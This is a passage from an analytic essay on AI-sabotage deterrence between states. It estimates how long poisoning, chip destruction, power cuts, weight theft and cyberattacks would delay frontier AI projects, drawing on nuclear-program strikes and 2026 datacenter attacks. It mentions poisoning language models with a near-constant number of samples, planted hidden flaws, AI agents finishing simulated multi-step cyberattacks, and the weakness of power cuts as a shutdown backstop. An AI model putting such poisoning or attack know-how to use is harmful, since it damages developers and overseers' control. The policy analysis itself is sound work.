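Restoring a checkpoint does not help if the corrupted material is still in the training data. Help Net Security describes research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stayed nearly constant, however large the training set. Poisoning even the biggest projects could therefore take little effort. But planting one bad behavior in a model is easier than making it worse at everything, and a rival that fears an intelligence recursion needs to make the model bad at research.

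Small losses add up if the attacks continue. If a developer loses two weeks of work to each attack and rivals manage one attack every ten weeks, the developer gets eight weeks of work out of every ten, and a project planned for 12 months takes 15. The tabletop exercises that Abecassis described followed a similar pattern.

### Loss of chips

Destroying chips does more lasting harm, but the delay depends on what share of them the attacker destroys. Suppose a developer has *W* months of computing left, loses a share *f* of its chips, and receives replacements after *R* months. If the work is unfinished when the replacements arrive, the delay is *f* × *R*. If the developer can finish before then on its remaining chips, the delay is *W* × *f*/(1 − *f*). The table assumes replacements take 12 months.

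| Share of chips lost | Delay with 3 months of work left | Delay with 24 months of work left |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | About 11 days | 1.3 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 6 months |
| 80% | 9.6 months | 9.6 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 12 months |

The top row assumes that a project loses roughly the same share of its chips as the share of Iran's centrifuges that the Stuxnet worm is thought to have damaged. A loss of that size hardly affects a project that is nearly finished. Even losing half the chips delays such a project by only three months, because the other half can finish the job before replacements arrive.

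Abecassis doubts that an attacker could reach most of a rival's chips. Different companies operate them at different sites, the hardware varies, and operators who spot a spreading attack can switch off the power. A developer could also make up part of the loss by moving chips from serving customers to training. But the calculation assumes that engineers can move a training run to whatever hardware survives, and a run designed for one large campus may be hard to divide among several smaller ones.

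The time needed to replace lost computing capacity also varies. Epoch AI found that companies build the biggest sites, from empty land to operation, in under two years, which is a reasonable estimate for rebuilding a destroyed campus. Repairing a damaged building or renting capacity elsewhere should be quicker. But a developer that cannot freely buy the best chips may wait much longer. Export controls make this a greater problem for Chinese companies than for American ones, although China also makes its own AI chips.

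This difference is a problem for MAIM because the country that is behind has the most reason to sabotage. If that country is China, its target is an American industry with many datacenters and good access to new chips. An American attack on Chinese hardware would probably buy more time, but the United States would need that time less.

An attack on chip factories, or a blockade of the kind Hendrycks and Khoja describe, could make everyone wait longer for replacement chips. However, a developer could still use the chips it already has, so the shortage would limit later projects more than the one under way.

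### Loss of power

Cutting a datacenter's electricity may not stop it, because operators already plan for blackouts. Hendrycks and colleagues include this seemingly gentler method among the attacks that states should prepare. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether American authorities could stop an out-of-control AI by shutting off its power. They cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept datacenters running after they lost their grid connection, and consider cutting grid power a weak backstop at best.

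Much of the analysis concerns legal obstacles, which would not hinder a foreign saboteur. It also examines the sites that run AI models for users, which can be much smaller than training sites. A training campus that draws a gigawatt needs far more backup equipment, and its owner might choose to protect only part of the load, since a training run can resume from a checkpoint. A blackout would then stop the run, but the developer would lose little more than the hours without power.

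Backup power is less useful when an attack sets the datacenter on fire. After Iran struck an Amazon datacenter in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, firefighters shut off both the main power and the generators, according to an Amazon notice quoted by 404 Media. Damage to power or cooling equipment can also keep a site closed long after the grid is working again.

### Theft of weights

Stealing a model's weights does not delay the victim, which still has the originals. It helps the thief catch up, but the victim can soon regain its lead. Suppose the victim works twice as fast as the thief and the theft puts them level. After six months, the thief would need another six months to reach the point the victim has already reached.

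A government that steals a rival's AI models must do so repeatedly to keep the gap small, and it needs enough chips to use them. But if a stolen model can do AI research, the thief can use it to help build a successor and speed up its own progress. Theft might reassure a government that mainly fears domination by a rival, but not one that fears a loss of control.

### Attacks on nuclear programs

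Governments have tried for decades to stop nuclear projects by force. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that the raid closed off one possible route to a bomb and pushed Iraq toward uranium enrichment, which was slower and technically harder. But it also led Saddam Hussein's government to set up a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Although the program was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons a decade later. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program.

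A raid on an AI company could have a similar effect. A government that had left AI to private firms might take over the work, fund it without regard to profit, and hide it. The developer would also keep more than Iraq did, because destroying a datacenter would not destroy the researchers' knowledge or copies of the weights stored far away. Still, Iraq needed ten years to recover, and gaining even two years on a frontier AI developer would be a large advantage for a rival.

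Stuxnet did limited damage to Iran's enrichment program. The worm sabotaged the machinery that controlled centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, probably in 2009 and 2010. MIRI cites an estimate that it affected about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, or around 1,000 of some 9,000. Iran replaced the losses within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

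Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) concludes that cyberattacks may slightly increase the power strong states already have over weak ones, contrary to the common view that hacking gives weak states an easy weapon against strong ones. It also concludes that defense is more feasible than many people think. Stuxnet, a worm that could damage one specific industrial process, took a great deal of skill, intelligence gathering and preparation to build. If such an attack is still that difficult, China or the United States might manage one against an AI project, but a country with a much smaller cyber force would struggle.

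In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which governments attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that governments were more likely to do this when they felt especially threatened by that state. An attack was more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if their foreign policies conflicted, or if the other state was highly autocratic.

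Their data show who attacks, but show less clearly how long an attack delays a project. They support Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that a frightened government may resort to sabotage. But many of the attacks took place in wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's raids on the Iranian reactor at Bushehr. The attackers also struck states without nuclear weapons, as the United States did at Fordow in Iran in 2025. A peacetime attack on an American or Chinese AI project would be very different, since both countries have nuclear weapons.

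### The attacks on Amazon's Gulf datacenters

Iran's attacks on Amazon in 2026 offer more direct evidence about datacenters. On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two datacenters in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone came down near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. According to the Uptime Institute, a datacenter advisory body cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the very largest. Iran said that Amazon was the target.

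AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are groups of datacenters. The zones are far enough apart that a local fire or power failure should affect only one. The strikes seriously impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. They damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to put out fires ruined more equipment. Banking apps and business services across the Gulf went down.

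AWS's repair estimates grew quickly. In the notice quoted by 404 Media, AWS expected to restore connections to the first zone hit in the Emirates within several hours after power returned. On March 2, it estimated "at least a day" for the damaged zone in Bahrain, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of later notices. That night AWS acknowledged the drone strikes and warned that recovery in both countries would be "prolonged."

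Drones disrupted the AWS Bahrain region again in late March, Amazon confirmed in a statement reported in CRN's *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East*. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. By April 30, AWS expected recovery to take several months, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from MongoDB, a database company whose customers used the sites.

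On September 15, AWS gave up on restoring data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirates zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS had first expected to reconnect that Emirates zone within hours. It was still working on the other two Emirates zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

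*The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported that more than six months after the attack, AWS had restored just five services in the Emirates and five in Bahrain. More than 130 were still disrupted in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still described Bahrain and parts of the Emirates as without service.

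The number of computers destroyed may explain little of this delay. Centrum.cz's Czech article *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, citing an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider, reports that the attack put 14 racks of servers out of action at the worst-hit site and affected five more. AWS could have replaced a few racks much faster than it could repair the structure, dry it out and restore its cooling. The fighting also continued, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy equipment slower and more expensive to deliver.

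Customers recovered much faster than the buildings did. Careem, a Middle Eastern ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day. According to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, AWS said most customers in the Emirates had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Customers who had kept all their data in the damaged zones lost it.

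An AI developer would fare better than the customers who lost everything but worse than Careem. It could keep copies of its weights abroad as easily as Careem kept its data, but it could not rent a gigawatt of AI chips overnight. Amazon could move its Gulf customers to other datacenters because they used a small part of its worldwide network. A developer that had put most of its computing into one campus would find no comparable capacity elsewhere.

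Iran also threatened a much larger AI project. In late March, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps listed 18 companies as possible targets, including American technology firms and G42, the Emirati company leading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. Iran then singled out Stargate UAE, which is linked to OpenAI, but never carried out the threat. Iran launched more than 2,800 drones and missiles toward the Emirates during the war, so they could presumably have reached the site.

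The threat may have had some effect anyway. OpenAI had agreed to be the campus's first tenant, but people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that it still had not signed a lease. The Journal did not establish that Iran was the reason. EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of major Gulf projects had generally continued, despite some delays and much higher insurance costs. Supply problems caused the delays, many of them due to the volume of datacenter construction worldwide and others to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

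### The strikes on Yandex

Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones struck three of the six datacenters of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, between October 8 and 11, 2026. Two sites shut down completely and the third lost several modules. The damaged sites housed three supercomputers that Yandex used to train its AI models, among other tasks. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian datacenters.

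Computing specialists cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought that smoke and soot had probably damaged all three supercomputers. They thought cleaning them could take months, and replacing their Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages. But on October 26, Yandex announced that the supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer sites. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that they were not yet back online.

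If Yandex's account is true, the attack interrupted work on the two machines at Sasovo, the first site hit, for at least 18 days but destroyed none of the computing capacity used for training. Yandex has reason to play down its losses, however. The machines are also tiny compared with the largest American campuses, and no one could move a gigawatt datacenter by truck in two weeks.

Yandex's other services recovered more slowly than Careem but much faster than Amazon's Gulf regions. The company restored access to its key services by the end of October, as Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports, and opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which usually takes months. According to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*, Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of customers' cloud data. The rest was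 lost because it was stored on damaged equipment without backups. Yandex had three undamaged datacenters and an urgent reason to rebuild, while Amazon could send customers abroad.

Early estimates were badly wrong in both cases. AWS expected recovery to take hours and ended up writing off an entire zone's data, while the specialists feared years of damage to machines that Yandex says survived. A government planning an attack on an AI project would face at least as much uncertainty, and would probably know less about the damage afterwards than the owner. It might stop too early because it wrongly believed it had ended the project, or attack again when the first strike had been enough.

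### Whether AI hacking favors the attacker

AI may have made cyberattacks easier since Lindsay wrote about Stuxnet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, simulated a corporate network and an industrial control system for AI systems to attack without human help. The corporate attack takes 32 steps, and the industrial one takes seven. The institute's paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), reports that with the same amount of computing, a model from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, and one from February 2026 completed 9.8. None of the models got past the third step of the industrial attack.

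Those results soon went out of date. In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. The model completed all 32 steps of the corporate attack in three of ten attempts. The following month the institute reported that a newer version had also completed the industrial attack in some attempts. The industrial test is more relevant to physical sabotage because computerized controls also run a datacenter's cooling and power systems.

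The simulated networks had no human defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Success there shows that an AI can link many steps into one attack, but not that it could get through the defenses of a well-guarded company. Frontier developers can also use their newest models to find and fix flaws in their own code before a rival has anything as good. A developer that is behind would often have to attack with a weaker AI than the one protecting its target.

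Attackers gain more where repairs are slow. A developer can fix its own software within days, but it also depends on power companies, equipment makers and building contractors. Some of these may take months to install an update, and an attacker needs only one of them to be late. AI could also weaken Abecassis's point about varied hardware, if a model could adapt one attack to many different systems with little effort. That would increase the share of chips an attacker could reach, which mostly determines how long the project is delayed.

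Better AI hacking seems likely to make break-ins easier, which would help thieves more than saboteurs trying to stop a project, because copying a file requires no lasting damage. Even after a skilled attack, engineers can go back to a checkpoint and use AI to find out what went wrong. Attacks may become more frequent, but their effects may not last much longer unless hackers can reliably destroy hardware.

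### The range of likely delays

The table gives rough estimates for a large developer that keeps copies of its weights in several places.

| Attack | Likely delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training run | Hours to weeks, or a few months if nobody notices | Checkpoints |
| Cut in grid power | None to a few days, unless equipment is damaged | Backup power |
| Physical damage to some sites | Weeks to several months | Yandex, the Gulf and spare capacity elsewhere |
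| Destruction of most chips | About one to two years, longer if new chips are scarce | Construction times |
| Theft of weights | None | The owner keeps the original |

The estimate for destroying most chips is the least certain, because no one has destroyed a frontier AI campus. The Gulf sites took longer to repair than the range for physical damage suggests, but an AI developer could do some of its work elsewhere during repairs. These figures leave out political effects. A developer might stop because its government became afraid to continue, or speed up because its government started paying for the project.

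A single covert attack therefore delays a project by between a few hours and about three months. That could matter in a very close race, but it would not usually erase a six-month lead. Destroying most of a developer's chips could erase that lead, but would almost certainly require open force or a cyberattack far more destructive than Stuxnet. The covert methods that MAIM's supporters prefer mostly cause the shortest delays.

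A rival that needs more than two years of delay would have to keep attacking or use the time it gains to reach an agreement. The bombing of the Osirak reactor delayed Iraq's nuclear program, but ending the program took a war and inspectors on the ground. The first drone strike on Amazon's Bahrain cloud region impaired only one zone, but the region went completely offline after the attacks resumed.

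## Buried, hardened and dispersed computing

An attack delays an AI project longest when it destroys chips, so a developer that expected sabotage would protect its chips first. It could bury them, spread them over many sites or even put them in orbit, and it could also improve its computer security. These measures all lower *p*, the chance that sabotage stops the project, but they take time, and a rival could attack before they were finished.

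### The cost of burial

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a frontier datacenter would take three to five times as long to build underground as on the surface, and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They also expect problems with cooling and later expansion. Companies now build the largest surface sites in under two years, so an underground one could take most of a decade.

Larry Hall, who sells bunkers through his Kansas firm Survival Condo, gives much lower figures. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), he estimates that building underground in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice the surface price, and takes over three years, compared with one and a half to three above ground. A shelter as large as a Manhattan city block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. Most of Hall's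 clients want smaller shelters, so his estimates may not hold for a gigawatt campus.

If they do hold, and such a campus needs 4 million square feet, or 40 of Hall's city blocks, the shell would cost $8 billion underground instead of $4 billion. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports a price of $30 billion for the first gigawatt of a planned campus in the United Arab Emirates, so burial would add about 13 percent. At that price per gigawatt, five gigawatts would cost $150 billion on the surface, so much of the several hundred billion dollars could be for computers that the developer would buy anyway, unless tunneling into deep rock costs many times Hall's figure. Governments could probably afford a bunker, but they might not have time to wait for it.

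Heat is a harder problem, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Carrying a gigawatt of heat out of a tunnel would take about 24 tonnes of water a second if the water warmed by 10°C. The equipment that releases the heat must stay on the surface, along with the power lines and entrances. Mint's *Decoded* points out that damage to power or cooling equipment can disable a datacenter whose servers are intact. Burial would still help the developer a great deal. Without it, a missile strike might destroy the chips and delay the project by a year or two. With the chips buried, the strike would instead force the developer to stop for repairs and resume from a checkpoint.

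Underground datacenters are difficult to expand. Each generation of chips tends to need more power and cooling per cabinet, and adding space requires digging rather than putting up another building as on a surface campus.

Surface defenses are much cheaper. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* cites an estimate that perimeter walls and protection for servers add 5 to 7 percent to a datacenter's cost. The estimate comes from a company that sells blast-proof panels. These defenses might limit the damage from a small drone, but they would not stop a heavy bomb.

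### The attack on Fordow

Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, under an estimated 80 to 90 meters of rock. On June 22, 2025, American B-2 bombers dropped twelve GBU-57 bombs on it. Each bomb weighs about 30,000 pounds and burrows deep into the ground before exploding. The crews aimed at two ventilation shafts so that one bomb could follow another down.

Breeden's *Centrifuges at Fordo ‘No Longer Operational,’ U.N. nuclear watchdog head says* describes the dispute that followed. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the site, but a leaked preliminary intelligence report found that it had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was confident that the centrifuges no longer worked, because they spin at supersonic speeds and cannot withstand violent shaking, but he would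 not say that the whole program had been wiped out. Chips have no moving parts, so they might survive the same shaking, but it might break their cooling pipes.

Iran did not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. The Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that the IAEA saw activity around Fordow in satellite images but could not tell what it was. The agency had also lost track of some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

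In October 2026, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged sites since June 2025, according to Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). Fordow therefore seems to have been out of use for at least 16 months. This doesn't quite refute the leaked estimate, because that estimate concerned the whole program and Iran had little reason to rebuild a plant that the United States might bomb again.

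Iran may also have had another site where it could enrich uranium. It declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*. Grossi said it might be an empty hall or might already contain centrifuges, according to JNS's *IAEA unsure of status of Iran’s new underground enrichment site*. An attack on a buried datacenter could similarly disable the building but leave copies of the model weights in unknown places.

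Fordow shows that some enemies can reach a project buried under rock. But only the United States has the GBU-57 bunker-buster bomb and the aircraft to carry it. China would struggle to reach an American bunker with conventional weapons, so burial would protect American chips from China better than Chinese chips from the United States.

### Training across distant sites

A developer can also spread its chips out. In a large training run, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After each step they average their adjustments to the weights so the copies stay the same. Chips that share one copy exchange results many times within a step, so they have to be close together, but the groups can be in different cities if the connection between them is fast enough.

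The adjustments for a model with a trillion weights take up two terabytes, about as much as the weights themselves. If a step takes ten seconds and the sites must exchange all the adjustments within that time, each site needs a connection of about 1.6 terabits per second. Distance adds little delay, because light travels through 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about five milliseconds.

Sites need much less bandwidth if they exchange adjustments less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps at a time. With one exchange every 500 steps, the connection in the example needs to carry only 3.2 gigabits per second. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the developer may need more computation to get an equally good model.

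In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers across three continents. The run took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, about a 300th of outside analysts' estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Larger projects have relied on fast private connections instead. Google trained the first Gemini Ultra model across several of its own datacenters, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced it was linking its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to train models together.

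Dispersal reduces the damage from a single attack, because losing one of ten equal sites would hardly delay a project that is nearly finished. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each site would have only a 35 percent chance of destroying all ten.

Dispersed sites may not fail independently. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that Amazon's usual backup arrangements failed in the Gulf because Iran damaged several sites at once. Hackers could also disrupt several sites at once through shared software or training data, and every extra site adds staff and network connections for them to exploit. Delaney mentions a far more extreme method: the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across the continental United States and set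 AI back by years. Dispersing datacenters within the country would offer little protection against such a pulse.

The United Arab Emirates is already considering burying and dispersing its datacenters. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a planned 5-gigawatt campus, originally meant to occupy 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi, would probably become a network of datacenters across the country, some perhaps underground. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* adds that officials were considering interceptors, jamming equipment and extra backup cooling, and might put facilities that handle military information inside mountains. G42, the company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

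The Emirati officials wanted protection from Iranian missiles and drones, which is an ordinary reason to harden a valuable building. This complicates the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that states agree not to fortify AI projects. As more governments harden datacenters because of wars like this one, a rival can infer less from a bunker about its owner's ambitions.

Developers may also need fewer chips over time. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence could slow AI but not halt it for good, because algorithms and hardware would keep improving without giant datacenters. A reader commenting on Delaney's review estimated that efficiency improves about threefold a year, which would reduce the cost of a billion-dollar training run to $4 million in five years. A government could easily hide a project of that size. Owners of the largest campuses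 would still have an advantage, though, since they would benefit from the same improvements.

### Datacenters in orbit

Several companies want to put AI computing in space, mainly for the constant sunlight. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025, and Google said that month that it planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

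Cooling is difficult in orbit too, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A flat panel at 27°C radiating from both sides sheds roughly 800 watts per square meter, so a gigawatt of chips would need more than a square kilometer of panels, in addition to the solar arrays that power the chips.

Thousands of small satellites would be hard to shoot down, but a rival could still sabotage them. They follow predictable paths, and their owners control them from the ground, which gives hackers a way in. An attack on them would kill nobody, so a government might find it easier to order than a missile strike on a rival's territory. However, the debris could hit the attacker's own satellites.

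### Security against the strongest states

Burial and dispersal do little against hackers. In 2024, RAND researchers published a scale of five security levels for protecting model weights. The highest level is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and that no fix could get them to level 4 or 5 within a few months.

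AI might speed this up by fixing flaws in software and by replacing staff. The reader who commented on Delaney's review points out that if AIs did all the programming, a developer wouldn't need most of the employees a foreign spy might recruit.

Better security can also increase what a rival stands to lose. A state that can steal the leader's models has some hope of keeping up, which is one reason Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that one country could gain a huge advantage. If the leader prevents theft, its lead becomes more durable. In the model, *L*, the rival's loss if the project succeeds, would then rise while *p* fell, so the rival would be more frightened and less able to act.

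Even very good security might not restore the owner's trust in its own model. Delaney points out that China could claim to have planted a hidden flaw in an American system whether or not it had done so. If American officials could not rule out such a flaw, they might hesitate to use the system for military purposes, and it would lose much of its strategic value.

### The danger at the start of hardening

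The earlier model treated *p* as fixed. Suppose instead that hardening will cut it from 0.95 to 0.6, while *L* stays at 100 and *c*, what the rival loses by attacking, stays at 30. If the rival attacks now, it loses 30 for certain and has a 5 percent chance of losing another 100, for an expected loss of 35. If it attacks after the hardening is complete, that chance rises to 40 percent and the expected loss to 70. The table also shows a milder and a more thorough form of hardening.

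| *p* after hardening | Loss if the rival attacks now | Loss if it waits | What happens after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 35 | 50 | The rival attacks and the builder continues |
| 0.6 | 35 | 70 | The rival attacks and the builder continues |
| 0.2 | 35 | 100 | The rival does not attack |

The last row supports Mazarr's argument that nobody has a reason to strike a project that nobody can disable. In that row, the rival also loses most by waiting. Thorough hardening leads to the calmest outcome, but the start of the work is more dangerous. Partial hardening is worse in another way, because the threat of sabotage would no longer make the builder halt, but the rival would still attack.

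The rival will usually be unsure what a construction site is for. Let *r* be the chance that the builder is making a bid for dominance, and suppose that the rival will know the truth by the time the work is complete. The rival's expected loss is 30 + 5*r* if it attacks now and 70*r* if it waits, because after waiting it will attack only if the bid is real. With these numbers, attacking now is better once *r* is above about 0.46, so a government might bomb a site it thought was probably harmless.

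Without hardening, the loss from waiting would be only 35*r*, which is never more than 30 + 5*r*, so the rival would do no worse by waiting until it was certain. Much of the danger in hardening comes from taking away that time.

A builder that foresaw this would have reason to hide the work. If it hardens openly and the rival attacks at once, it can expect a gain of 5 from the project and 10 in damage, so it would do better to halt. If it hardens in secret and the rival attacks only later, it can expect a gain of 40 and the same damage. Secret hardening is therefore worth trying if the chance of going unnoticed is above one in seven. A threat to attack at the first sign of hardening would discourage builders from hardening openly but encourage them to do it in secret, which is harder for a rival to interpret if discovered.

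### When only missiles are left

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are especially worried about hardening that stops hackers and saboteurs but not missiles. Deterrence would then depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which they call "dangerously unstable." They imagine a government that fires missiles at a datacenter because it wrongly believes its opponent is training its best model there, perhaps because the opponent has started hiding its work. Imperfect defenses could create the same danger. If one fearful state lacked the skill to get past them, or could do too little damage once inside, it might see missiles as the only way to protect itself.

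In the model, the effect on peace is less clear. A rival with only missiles has more to lose by attacking, so it will attack less often, and a builder that expects heavy damage has more reason to halt. But a government that misjudges a missile strike may start a nuclear war, whereas a misjudged cyberattack only wastes some malware.

A rival that can no longer hack its way in might also give up on sabotage. The commenter on Delaney's review expects that China would then be reluctant to escalate and would speed up its own project instead. That would avoid a missile strike but bring back the race that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that such a race also increases the risk of nuclear escalation, and they do not claim to know whether racing or deterrence is more dangerous.

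This suggests that the order of protection matters. If a state buried its chips but left its networks with ordinary security, rivals could still interfere without bombs, which they could not do if it secured its networks first. Delaney lists avoiding level 5 security among the policies that someone who preferred MAIM to an American race might support. But burial is much easier to see than better computer security, so burying the chips first might alarm rivals more, even though it is the safer order.

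### Making the transition safer

Fordow is a useful test of the timing argument because the world learned about it before it was running. Western leaders revealed the site in September 2009, and Iran began enriching uranium there around the end of 2011. Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity," in which enough of its program would be underground to survive an Israeli attack. According to the model, Israel should have struck before Iran reached that point.

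The attack on Fordow came almost 16 years after the plant was exposed. One likely reason for the delay is that the United States, unlike Israel, could still expect to reach the plant after it was complete, so it lost less by waiting. Negotiation also removed some of the pressure to attack. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow and gave inspectors regular access. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment there the following year. Tension was high when the hardening began, but the hardening did not make war unavoidable.

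A builder could reduce the danger by hardening in small, visible steps. If the next step would lower *p* only from 0.95 to 0.9, the rival would lose 40*r* by waiting for it, and an immediate attack would make sense only if *r* were above 0.86. Small steps help only if the rival learns something between them. Otherwise they amount to one large step, and the rival may notice too late that it has lost its chance.

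Hardening early, before anyone thinks superintelligence is close, would also help, as would reducing what the rival has to fear. If *L* were 50 instead of 100, waiting would add 17.5 to the rival's expected loss instead of 35. The mutual promises not to pre-empt that Mazarr proposes might help a little, but defenses of its own would reassure a rival more. Hardening would be safest if both states did it at about the same pace. The United States and China start from different positions, because American companies have more chips to protect and only the American air force has bombs like those it used on Fordow.

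Some hardening might be less threatening because it takes so long. Delaney notes that protecting American AI would take so much time and money that China might catch up in the meantime. If a developer with a six-month lead stopped for a year to build a bunker, it would fall behind its rival before the bunker was finished. But a developer in a hurry would more likely keep training on the surface during construction, then move the chips underground. Its rival would see a bunker being built and a training run still exposed nearby, which is when an early attack is most tempting.

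Inspectors could confirm that a bunker holds ordinary servers, but they would also learn where its entrances and cooling pipes are, which an attacker would target. In March 2026, the IAEA found new damage to the entrance buildings of Iran's underground enrichment plant at Natanz, according to JNS's *IAEA detects fresh damage to Iran’s Natanz nuclear facility*. A government that expected war might therefore refuse inspections, even though they could help prevent it.

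## Whether a rival can detect a dangerous project in time

Satellites can show a government that its rival is building a gigawatt campus or digging a bunker, but not how close the rival is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold considers this MAIM's critical weakness. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that the United States and China would each have to follow the other's frontier research well enough to know when to intervene, and that both are likely to fail.

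### Visible and hidden signs of progress

Arnold thinks Hendrycks and colleagues rely too heavily on what a rival can see, mainly chips, computing capacity and datacenters. Progress may depend just as much on better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from less data, none of which show up in satellite images.

His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and equipment than American companies were using for frontier models, and partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

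R1 was a fairly mild surprise, because it only brought DeepSeek close to the American frontier and DeepSeek published the model. Since the largest campuses also gain from better algorithms, a government can still count chips to identify projects that might become dangerous, but it can't tell from the count which of them already are. The 10,000 AI researchers that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine would need a lot of hardware, but a datacenter running them might look much like one answering customers' questions when seen from outside.

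Arnold describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's AI project. American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington might then order sabotage, and China might retaliate. Or the spies might miss a powerful new model design, and Washington would do nothing until China had superintelligence.

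A government that suspects a breakthrough by its rival can wait for better information or attack immediately. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to. This fear and the "hair-trigger" warning from Rehman and colleagues are both less convincing when only datacenters are at risk, but Arnold's point about mistakes does not depend on such a spiral.

China may find it easier to monitor American AI projects than the United States does to monitor Chinese ones. China has to follow at least a dozen American frontier developers, but Arnold considers their security lax, and spies can work more freely in an open society. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to their government, although many publish their models, which tells outsiders a good deal. American leaders might therefore have to make decisions with worse information than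 Chinese leaders have.

Spying can also make a rival more hostile. A spy who reports on a model's abilities can also steal the methods behind it, so the rival can't easily tell whether the spying is meant to monitor its project or to catch up with it. The rival may respond with more secrecy, or spread false reports that make its AI look weaker than it is. Once a government knows that its rival does this, it will be less reassured when its own spies report that the rival's AI is weak.

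Accurate intelligence doesn't help leaders who misunderstand it. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could therefore receive an accurate report on an American project and still fail to see what it would make possible.

### The start of an intelligence recursion

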